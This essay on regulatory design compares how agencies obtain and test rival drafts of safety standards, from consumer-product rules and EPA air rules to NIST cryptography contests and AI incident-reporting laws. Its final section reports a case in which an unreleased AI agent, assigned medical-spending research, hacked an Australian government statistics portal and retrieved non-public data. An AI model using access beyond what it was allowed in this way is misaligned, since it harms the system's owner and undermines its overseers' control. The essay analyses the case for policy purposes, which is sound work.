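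The Commission had enough money to fund a second draft, so cost doesn't explain why it stopped at one. Its contribution to Consumers Union, including the reserve, came to $91,745. A second offeror on the same terms would have cost about 0.06% of the roughly $157 million that Congress provided to the Commission up to the end of the 1977 budget year. Staff time and volunteers were probably scarcer than money. A second set of committees would have needed its own engineers and consumer representatives, and the staff were already taking too long to evaluate one draft at a time.

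### What remained after 1978 and 1981

Congress amended the Act in November 1978. The main change for outside authors appears to have been that the Commission no longer had to ask for offers before writing a standard itself.

In August 1981 Congress abolished this process. The present law, in the U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules*, still lets anyone submit an existing standard, but people can no longer offer to write the mandatory one. They can only tell the Commission that they intend to write or modify a voluntary standard. If the Commission finds that a voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and that companies are likely to comply with it, it has to end its own proceeding. Under the 1972 Act, the Commission could turn down the mower industry's standard and look for another author, but today it would first have to find that the industry's standard was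 inadequate or that too few companies would follow it.

One useful duty from the 1981 changes is still in force. When the Commission proposes a rule, it must explain why it did not propose any standard, or part of a standard, that someone submitted in response to its invitation. It must also describe reasonable alternatives and briefly say why it rejected them. The law lets it propose a submitted standard whole, use part of it, or combine parts of several. New York's office could adopt a similar duty for AI standards with little effort, and officials would then have to answer a rival draft clause by clause.

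The Commission's duty to explain why it rejected a standard has three weaknesses, however. Nobody can ask a court to review the explanation on its own, although it becomes part of the record if someone challenges the final rule. Since 2008 the Commission has also been able to skip the early notice inviting standards. People can still submit them, but it is less clear that the Commission must then explain a rejection. Finally, the duty covers only existing standards, so an outside group would have to pay for a complete draft before the Commission owed it an explanation. The mower manufacturers already had a text in 1973, but Consumers Union wrote its draft only after the Commission had selected the group and agreed to help pay.

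## What studies of rulemaking show about first drafts and consultation

Few American agencies have had to look for outside authors to write their standards, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission did. American agencies usually rely on notice and comment, and New York's new office will probably do the same with its AI rules. If comments could expose everything a rival draft would, there would be no need to pay for a rival draft.

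Scholars disagree about how much public comments influence rules. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes one camp that regards the comment period as largely for show, and another that thinks comments inform rules even though some groups rarely take part. The statistical evidence comes from American rules on subjects other than AI.

### Whose comments change a rule

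Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 to see whose requests matched the changes between the proposed and final versions. Only businesses influenced the final text, and their influence grew with their share of the comments.

This doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes. A company that can't run a proposed test on its equipment will complain, and a competent agency will fix the mistake whoever points it out. Officials may also propose a stricter rule than they want so that they can make concessions. And because the study starts from the published proposal, its figures don't include any requirement that a company had already persuaded the agency to leave out.

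Other commenters may do better when they work together. The interviewer in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies change rules after comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found little evidence that they help, although groups may choose to campaign when they already expect to win or lose. On this evidence, an AI safety group would do better to write one detailed comment with hospitals and insurers than to collect 100,000 form letters.

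### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed 90 rules from the first contacts about them to revisions years later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the rules between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic emissions from industries such as boat building and coke production. For existing plants, the law required limits at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. Law students read the EPA's log of letters, calls and meetings for each rule, then classified the agency's responses to the most significant comments as weakening or strengthening the rule.

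| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 170 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |
| Rules they challenged afterwards, by petition or lawsuit | 9 | 4 |

The two sides jointly challenged another seven rules. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule before the proposal.

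About half of industry's early contacts came from formal EPA requests for information, so they weren't all lobbying. The paper also states that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public interest groups, but its own averages, 84 against 0.7, give a ratio of about 120 to one, which is still lopsided. Senator Elizabeth Warren has used the 170 figure to criticise the system, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* disputes her argument.

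Some of those early contacts included complete drafts. A corporate official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese about leading a nine-month project to turn the company's operating practices into a regulation. The company gave the EPA the resulting 300-page document, which included technical data, before the agency had really started work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". Independent authors probably didn't know that a rule was coming, so they could hardly have responded with a competing draft.

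EPA staff had good reason to welcome such help. One official told Coglianese that if the agency relied on textbooks, it would write ridiculous rules because it didn't understand what it was regulating. An AI regulator would have the same worry, so it would probably start talking to developers long before it published anything. If it wants rival drafts, it needs to call for them when those talks begin.

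Once the EPA had published a proposal, commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the agency made changes on 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures have several weaknesses. The EPA usually didn't name the commenters, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public interest groups. The researchers also couldn't tell large changes from small ones. The students often disagreed about some classifications, especially changes that favoured public interest groups. The reliability score for those changes was 0.36, and the researchers treated scores well below 0.75 as weak.

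Rules that attracted more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. But weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, which were presumably not asking for weaker rules. Wagner and colleagues think this is because both sides comment more on the same rules. The length or contentiousness of the rules may therefore explain part of the 0.56 correlation.

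The study shows that on most of these rules, the EPA heard from almost nobody outside industry and government while it was writing its draft. It can't show how much those early contacts changed the proposals, because nobody knows what the agency would have proposed without them. The researchers suspect that the process is at fault, because people generally regard the EPA as hard to capture by ordinary means such as gifts or promises of jobs.

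The imbalance may be smaller for AI. Businesses sent about 57% of the comments in Yackee and Yackee's sample, compared with 81% for the air rules, and frontier AI attracts more public attention than boat building. But people who follow the news about AI may not respond to a consultation on how to classify a false alarm.

### Why outsiders were missing

Public interest groups did take some action on the air rules. The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, and environmental groups probably brought nearly all of the lawsuits behind them. Such suits are cheap and usually succeed, because the court only has to decide whether the agency missed a deadline. They also made sense because toxic emissions from large plants had been almost unregulated, so any standard was an improvement.

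But the deadlines may have weakened the standards, because an agency in a hurry depends more on whoever can supply information quickly, which is usually the industry. AI safety groups could make the same mistake if they spend their budgets on getting a standard adopted early and have nobody left to work on its definitions.

Outsiders also need to stay involved after a rule is final. The EPA revised about 70% of the air rules at least once, and those rules averaged five revisions each. It made most of these revisions without notice and comment. If an AI regulator paid independent authors only until it adopted a standard, developers could later loosen the standard through a series of technical amendments that no outsiders were reading.

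### Why a comment is a poor substitute for a draft

US law makes it hard for an agency to replace its proposal with a very different one suggested by a commenter. If the final rule isn't a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, the agency has to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Removing a requirement rarely causes this problem, but adding one or changing the whole approach may. Wagner and colleagues suggest this as one reason requests to strengthen the air rules failed more often. They point out that an agency may find it quicker to reject a fundamental objection and risk a lawsuit.

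For example, a federal agency might propose that developers report incidents within 15 days of confirming them. After the comment period, it could probably remove a category of incident without another round of comments. But it might need another round if a commenter convinced it to start the deadline at the first suspicion of an incident and extend the rule to internal systems.

An agency that published two complete drafts together could probably adopt either one without restarting the rulemaking, because everyone would have had a chance to comment on both. US agencies can already do this under notice and comment, so it would address much of the problem without new legislation.

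### When more information shuts people out

Wagner gave a more general explanation in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator's decisions through excessive information and the effort of processing it. Companies can do this without bribing anyone or even intending the result.

Courts expect an agency to answer every significant comment, and they usually refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. A company therefore protects itself by raising every objection it might need later and attaching evidence for each. It faces no penalty for submitting too much. Agency staff have to deal with all of it, and so does anyone who wants to challenge it, so groups with little money drop out. The agency then hears mostly from the companies whose submissions made the record so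 long.

Groups that drop out can also lose the right to raise objections in court. In *Mossville Environmental Action Now v. EPA*, a 2004 case over one of the air rules, the court refused to hear several of the groups' objections because the groups had not filed written comments. They tried to rely on a state's comments, but the court found those too vague.

Even a well-organised group would struggle with a very long record. Suppose an AI developer submits 20,000 pages and a safety group has one analyst who reads 40 pages an hour. Reading everything would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, but a 60-day comment period lasts less than nine weeks. AI tools make reading faster than it was in 2010, but they also make long submissions easier to write.

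The air rules fit Wagner's argument but don't prove it. Outside groups were missing from more than half of the comment periods, as she would expect. But they may have stayed away because they preferred deadline lawsuits or thought the rules were good enough.

Given her argument, a regulator should control the form of disclosure rather than reduce the amount. Companies can flood the regulator with paper and still keep the important facts secret. An AI developer could submit 20,000 pages of test results and leave out the one test it abandoned, and less disclosure would make that omission even harder to notice. The regulator could, for example, require developers to submit incidents as a searchable table with a fixed set of columns.

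### Writing one text together

In negotiated rulemaking, the affected parties write the proposal together. Congress formally authorised the method in 1990. An agency appoints a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, that includes its own representative and people from each affected group. The committee tries to reach agreement, usually unanimous, on a text. The agency generally publishes the agreed text as its proposal and then takes public comments, as in ordinary rulemaking.

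For AI, this would let a safety group help the committee define "incident", instead of objecting to the definition months later. But the committee would still produce only one draft, and a developer could block any clause by withholding its agreement. The agency could then write its own rule, so the developer's leverage would depend on how much the agency wanted agreement.

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Coglianese found that negotiation did not save time or prevent lawsuits, the two benefits its supporters expected. The EPA's twelve completed negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for its significant rules in general. Opponents challenged six of the twelve in court, but only about a quarter of the EPA's significant rules overall.

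Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each negotiated rule had the usual one-in-four chance of a challenge, six or more of the twelve would end up in court about 5% of the time by luck. Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate. They may pick subjects where agreement looks likely, which would make Coglianese's results stronger evidence against negotiation, or subjects where they already expect a fight, which would partly explain the lawsuits.

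Philip Harter, a lawyer and mediator who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had included rules that didn't belong in the comparison and had blamed negotiation for delays that the agency caused later. By his count, negotiation cut the time needed to make a rule by about a third. He also thought that several of the lawsuits were minor or concerned matters outside the agreement. Harter had a professional interest in the method, but his point about the lawsuits is fair, because a company that sues over a technical detail hasn't rejected the whole bargain. Even after his reply, the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits doesn't have much support.

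Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein used interviews from eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules to study what participants thought. People who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the final rule, and reported learning more. Their ratings may be a little generous, since people who have spent months in meetings have reason to believe the meetings were worthwhile. Everyone on a committee could also be satisfied with a rule that fails to protect people who took no part in the negotiations.

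The finding about learning is the most useful one for AI standards. An outside author could learn a lot in a few days with a developer's engineers, and the engineers might find that a requirement they feared is easy to meet. A regulator could get much of this learning without requiring anyone to agree by holding joint technical sessions first and then having the authors write separate drafts.

The EPA later moved towards a less formal method. *Environmental Policy Can Happen* (Rinfret and Cook, 2014) describes how its transport and air quality office adopted "shuttle diplomacy", in which officials go back and forth between the parties. This takes less organising than a committee. But if the parties meet officials separately, a safety group can't challenge a developer's figures unless the officials pass them on.

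### How the EU's code of practice was written

A regulator can also ask a neutral author to write a single draft and consult everyone else on it. The EU tried this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, rights holders and civil society signed up to take part.

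| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Opening meeting | 30 September 2024 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 |

The chairs published a first draft six weeks after the opening meeting, much faster than in most of the examples from US rulemaking. They deliberately left many details open. The final code came out about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

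Participants could comment in writing on each draft and attend working-group meetings. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops gave developers privileged access and that civil society groups had little chance to speak in the large online meetings.

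The chairs had good reason to meet developers separately, since companies might not discuss their systems in front of competitors. But developers could use the workshops to argue for weaker rules where nobody could answer them. The chairs could have kept the separate meetings and made the process fairer by publishing a summary of each argument for changing the draft and giving others time to respond.

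The list of systemic risks that developers had to assess shrank from six kinds in the first draft to four in the third. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The third draft listed four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The final code kept the four and also required developers to look for other systemic risks. The chairs cut the number of safety commitments from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final code, partly by merging them, so the lower number doesn't by itself mean a weaker code.

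Civil society groups objected that the code had made the protection of fundamental rights largely optional. Organisations representing authors and publishers thought the copyright rules were too weak. Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because it thought the drafts neglected the threat to reliable news. Developers complained that the code was too demanding, and Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

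It is hard to say how much the workshops influenced these changes, because the chairs also had to stay within the AI Act and the US government had criticised the code. The developers could also refuse to sign, which gave them leverage no other participant had. A neutral author who needs the companies' signatures may weaken a clause without hearing a good argument against it.

Still, most of the leading developers accepted the chairs' text. Publishing successive drafts also gave some of the benefits of a rival draft, because critics could compare the third text with the first and see what had been removed. A regulator that can use only one author could at least require a published reason for every clause that becomes looser between drafts.

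But an earlier draft by the same authors is likely to share their blind spots. The working groups divided the code by subject, so they weren't writing competing versions of the same clauses.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A more recent example of a supposedly neutral draft comes from Britain. In September 2026, King Charles brought technology companies together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes transatlantic relations, published ten Dumfries House Principles for AI on 4 December. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the text developed through confidential discussions that Ditchley facilitated.

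Accounts of who wrote the principles differ. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* credits Ditchley with drafting them, but The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says they were developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The companies therefore seem to have helped shape the text, which would make the process closer to a private negotiation with a host than to the EU's use of independent chairs.

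It isn't clear that anyone signed the principles either. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the text but none has formally signed it. Until someone publishes a list of signatures, it is safer to say that the companies support the principles.

The principles wouldn't count as a safety standard in any case, because they include no way to check compliance. One is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", which a company could endorse without changing any of its tests. The proposed absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems come closer to a rule, but the principles leave them to a future international agreement.

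The King said the discussions had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the participants have not published what they disagreed about. That may have helped them talk freely, but it also means a regulator can't find out whether anyone proposed a stricter limit and, if so, why the others rejected it. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, who heads an international association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep deciding alone what happens.

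### Alternatives that agencies write themselves

Some laws already require officials to compare several options. The best-known American example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency takes an action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a large dam, it must publish a study of the action's effects and the alternatives. Since 2023 the Act has required the study to cover a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the project's purpose. Agencies normally include the option of doing nothing.

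The Act requires an agency to look at the alternatives and explain its decision, but the agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies wide latitude in how they meet this requirement.

An agency can exclude most rival options by how it describes a project's purpose. When the FAA considered expanding the airport at Toledo, Ohio, as a cargo hub, it examined only two options in detail, approving the expansion and doing nothing. Opponents argued that the cargo company could use another airport. In 1991 a federal appeals court accepted the FAA's approach because the agency's aim was to help launch a cargo hub in Toledo.

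Another appeals court was stricter in 1997. The Army Corps of Engineers had approved a reservoir to supply both the town of Marion, Illinois, and a nearby water district. It had assumed that the two had to share one source, so it never seriously studied supplying them separately. The court ruled that the Corps had to examine that assumption.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake when it calls for drafts. If it asked for "a workable system for reporting confirmed incidents", it would exclude every draft that starts the reporting deadline at first suspicion. If it asked instead for a system that gives the government early warning of dangerous behaviour, drafts could start the deadline at either suspicion or confirmation.

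Even when the purpose is broad enough, officials may write alternatives that they expect to reject. A regulator that wants a 15-day reporting deadline can make it look sensible by comparing it with no reporting at all and with reporting every alarm within an hour. An executive order also requires US agencies to assess alternatives to major rules. Robert Hahn and colleagues reviewed 48 of these rules from the late 1990s and found that agencies estimated the costs and benefits of alternatives for fewer than a third of them.

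The easiest way to recognise a foil is to see how much work went into it. A real alternative has definitions, procedures and cost estimates as detailed as those of the preferred option, and it has been through the same tests. It is also likely to be better if its author wants it adopted. Officials who write both a proposal and its alternatives have little reason to make the alternatives good. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must now explain why it didn't propose a standard that someone submitted. This avoids the problem, because the people who write those standards usually want the Commission to adopt them.

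## Whether rival standards can be tested side by side

Once a regulator has two serious drafts, it needs a way to test them against each other. The best precedent comes from cryptography, where NIST has run three large public contests since 1997 to choose the algorithms that protect things like bank transfers and private messages.

### How the cryptographic contests ran

The first contest was held to replace the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed in the 1970s with secret advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). Outsiders suspected for years that the agency had planted a weakness. The standard's keys had also become too short, and in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build found one in 56 hours. NIST let anyone submit a design for the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), or attack the entries.

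NIST received 21 designs and accepted 15 as complete. Each came with a full specification, working code and the designers' own analysis. Cryptographers spent nearly two years trying to break the designs and timing them on everything from large computers to smart cards. Several cryptographers who had entered their own designs helped break Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough. It chose Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers, largely because it ran well on many kinds of hardware.

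The second contest was for a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The third was for algorithms that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

| Contest | Call for entries | Received | Accepted as complete | Left after each later cut | Standard published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 2001 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2007 | 64 | 51 | 14, then 5 | 2015 |
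| Post-quantum | 2016 | 82 | 69 | 26, then 15 | 2024 (first three) |

The last two contests each took almost eight years, which would be far too long for frontier AI. But a contest over a few definitions would require much less testing.

After NIST picked Keccak as the winner of its SHA-3 contest, it proposed changing some settings for the final standard to make the algorithm faster, with a smaller security margin. Cryptographers objected that they had spent years attacking a different version, and NIST went back to the original settings. A merged AI standard would also need its own round of tests, because earlier tests would have covered only the separate drafts.

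SIKE is the best-known failure from the post-quantum contest. It had unusually small keys, and in July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They released their code so others could run the attack. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

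The attack relied on a theorem from 1997, and SIKE's method had been public since 2011, so experts had missed the flaw for eleven years, including almost five years of the contest. NIST had prepared for such surprises by choosing algorithms based on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery would be less likely to break them all. A regulator could similarly keep the runner-up draft ready in case the chosen standard fails.

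### The suspected back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST held no contest for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that it included in a standard in June 2006. Computers use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. The generator relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. Someone with that number and about 32 bytes of the generator's output could predict all its later output.

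NIST's records show that the NSA supplied the points. In a 2004 email to a NIST cryptographer, a contractor working on the standard wrote that the NSA had rejected another way of generating one of the points, and said he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

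The suspicion that the NSA kept the secret number is well supported, but no public document proves it. In 2015 the agency's research director said it was "regrettable" that the NSA had not dropped its support for the generator after the 2007 discovery, but he did not admit to a back door.

NIST had published a draft and invited comments, and cryptographers found faults in the generator before the final version came out, so a lack of public comment doesn't explain what happened. Users also had alternatives, because the standard contained three other generators. But the NSA did not have to justify its choice of points, and no rule required NIST to remove an entry when somebody found a serious fault. In the post-quantum contest, NIST required entrants to explain where every constant came from, to help rule out back doors.

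An AI regulator could easily adopt that rule by requiring each author to explain every number in a draft. A developer that proposed 15 days for incident reports would have to say why it did not propose five. Authors might make up a justification afterwards, but their rivals could challenge it.

### What carries over to a safety standard

The cryptographic contests had complete specifications, criteria NIST announced in advance, rivals who gained from finding faults, and failures that anyone could reproduce. A contest between AI safety standards could easily have the first two. But lawyers can disagree about what a term like "reasonable belief" means in a safety standard, whereas all correct implementations of AES give exactly the same output for the same input.

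A cryptographer who breaks a competing design gets a publication and improves the chances of their own entry. An AI regulator could similarly reward critics by offering a prize to anyone who finds a realistic case in which a draft gives a clearly bad result. Finding enough critics is a bigger problem, because a contest over AI standards might attract three teams, while the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) had 15.

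Side-by-side tests suit definitions and deadlines better than technical safeguards, whose failures are much harder to reproduce. Anyone can easily check some faults in wording, such as the word "deployed" in OpenAI's blueprint. But nobody can tell from reading a standard whether monthly safety tests are frequent enough, or whether tired staff would ignore an alarm.

Companies also adapt to a standard, which has no close parallel in a contest between algorithms. A developer that knows how a law defines an incident may arrange its internal inquiries so that fewer events qualify. A regulator could prepare by hiring a lawyer to read each draft as a reluctant company would and look for the least it could do to comply, which is probably the closest equivalent to attacking a cipher.

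### Applying drafts to past incidents

A regulator could start by working out what each draft would have required in past incidents. The file on each incident should show only what people knew at each point, because the warning signs will seem obvious to readers who know the outcome. The set should also include some harmless events, because otherwise a draft that required companies to report everything would score best.

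The regulator shouldn't rely too much on the score. Suppose two drafts are tested on twelve serious incidents and differ on four, with draft A catching three that draft B misses and B catching one that A misses. If the drafts were equally good, A would do at least this well on those four 31% of the time by luck. The reason for each miss is more useful than the count, since a single case can expose a bad definition.

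Authors may also write their drafts to fit famous incidents. Holding some cases back until the drafts are in would make this more difficult, though well-informed authors would still guess which ones to expect. A harder problem is that the record contains only incidents somebody noticed. If companies rarely look for a certain kind of failure, a draft that ignores it will look adequate.

Testing drafts against past incidents also can't show how they would handle a hazard with no precedent. Invented cases help, and rival authors have a reason to write difficult ones for each other. But people can only invent cases they can imagine, and SIKE's designers presumably did not imagine the attack that broke it. A draft with a broad duty to report unexplained behaviour might do better in a new situation than one with a precise list of incidents to report, even if the list does better on past cases.

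### Measuring whether assessors agree

If assessors who apply a draft separately to the same cases often disagree about what it requires, companies and officials will probably disagree too.

Simple agreement rates can be misleading because most events in a log are harmless. For example, two assessors might each mark 10 of 100 events as reportable but choose only five of the same ones. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so they agree 90% of the time. But two people who each marked 10 events at random would agree 82% of the time on average. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

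(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The study of toxic air pollution rules treated scores well below 0.75 as weak, so this definition would probably need rewriting.

A draft can get a high agreement score and still be bad. Assessors would agree almost perfectly on how to apply a rule that required reports only after a death, but that rule would miss nearly every early warning. They can also agree because they share a mistake, especially if they all used to work for the same few companies. The regulator should therefore consider agreement together with the results from past incidents, and use assessors with different backgrounds.

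### Trying a draft before adopting it

In a trial, a few developers could follow the drafts for six months. Staff at each company could apply both drafts to the same alarms and record which alarms each draft would require them to report. The trial would produce figures that the other two tests can't, such as the hours of work per report and how often staff abandon a procedure because it is too slow.

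A trial is unlikely to show whether a standard prevents rare disasters. If a certain kind of incident happens about once every ten years across the industry, a six-month trial has only a 5% chance of including one. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than others. A developer that dislikes a draft has an incentive to make it look expensive, and although the regulator could check the reported hours against staff records, it would have trouble detecting a company that worked slowly on purpose.

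### NIST's testbed with withheld data

In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that might help with some of this. NIST's plan (2026) describes a service to which outsiders can submit datasets or AI models. The models then perform tasks on data their developers have never seen, and NIST publishes their scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from only one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

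The testbed scores AI models, and the plan does not mention adding written standards. But a regulator could copy the method by building a withheld set of incident files and scoring every draft standard on it. NIST wants the testbed to eventually handle sensitive but unclassified information, which might include redacted logs.

A regulator could also give the models the incident files and ask which events each draft covers. If several models agree under one draft and disagree under another, the second may be vaguer. This would be an easy way to find clauses that need human attention. But the test would need an answer key, and people might disagree about the right answers. The models could also make the same errors, and the companies that built them would have a stake in the result.

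### Two real deadlines and an invented one

California's and New York's incident reporting rules make a good small test, because both texts are public. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, according to the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts that period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Both laws set a 24-hour limit for reporting imminent danger and let developers amend a report later.

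A hypothetical third draft keeps New York's deadline and adds a duty to review weekly the logs of all AI agents, including those in training or testing.

The test case is a June 2026 break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An unreleased OpenAI agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the access and its own response in a September statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

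The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, puts it in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in counting from the Australian date, or 84 from the American date.

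This exercise tests only the wording of the drafts, not which law applied. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The table is based on the assumption that the break-in counted as a reportable incident and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August.

| Draft | Report due | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| Invented draft, if the weekly review finds the break-in | 29 June at the latest | 10 |
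| Invented draft, if the review misses it | 15 August | 57 |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 83 |

Either state's deadline would have produced a report sooner than OpenAI's email, but the two deadlines are only 12 days apart. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August, at least 43 days after it happened, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that delay.

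A weekly review could help more than a shorter deadline even if it often missed break-ins. Suppose California kept its 15-day deadline and added the review. If the review found the break-in, the report would be due by day 22 instead of day 69, 47 days sooner. Cutting the deadline to 72 hours would save 12 days, so a review with about a one-in-four chance of finding the break-in would save as much time on average.

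The review might be expensive, though. According to Information Age, OpenAI found the break-in while searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Staff would have to rely on software to pick out suspicious runs, and even if it flagged only one in a million, they would have a thousand to read for every billion. A trial could show whether this is practical. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it lets them decide how often to look.

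The invented draft also has an unfair advantage because its author knew about the Medicare break-in before writing it. It would need to do well on cases its author had not seen before anyone could call it better. The weekly review would save no time in an incident that a company notices immediately.

### What the same case shows about definitions

The assumption that the break-in was reportable matters more than any of the deadlines. California's definition of a reportable incident covers theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare break-in, and the public accounts don't describe the agent as deceiving OpenAI, so a literal reading would probably not require a report. New York's amended bill, on the New York State Senate website,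 begins its definition with the same clause on model weights.

An earlier New York bill, also published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It covered a model that acted by itself in ways no user had requested, if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Assessors could easily disagree about whether reading files on a statistics server meets that test. The earlier text would probably cover more incidents but lead to less agreement among assessors, so a regulator would have to decide how much vagueness to accept for wider coverage.

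New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents contains a smaller ambiguity. The period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred "or" when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The sensible reading is that the earlier of the two applies, but a company's lawyer might argue that the company can use either. Adding "whichever comes first" would fix this, and a few assessors working separately would probably notice the problem within an hour.

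All three drafts require a developer to report to a state office, but none requires it to tell the owner of the system its agent broke into. New York's office can choose to pass reports to other government bodies. SB 53 mentions the federal government and state agencies but not foreign governments. Australia might therefore have learned nothing even if the developer had reported on time. Applying the drafts to a real incident reveals this gap, which comparing them with each other would not.

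Even a duty to notify the owner would need more detail. OpenAI's email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Information Age found that staff took almost 36 hours to notice it. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the break-in nine days after the email. A better draft would require the developer to keep trying until a responsible official confirmed receipt. It could also let the developer send incomplete information first. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".
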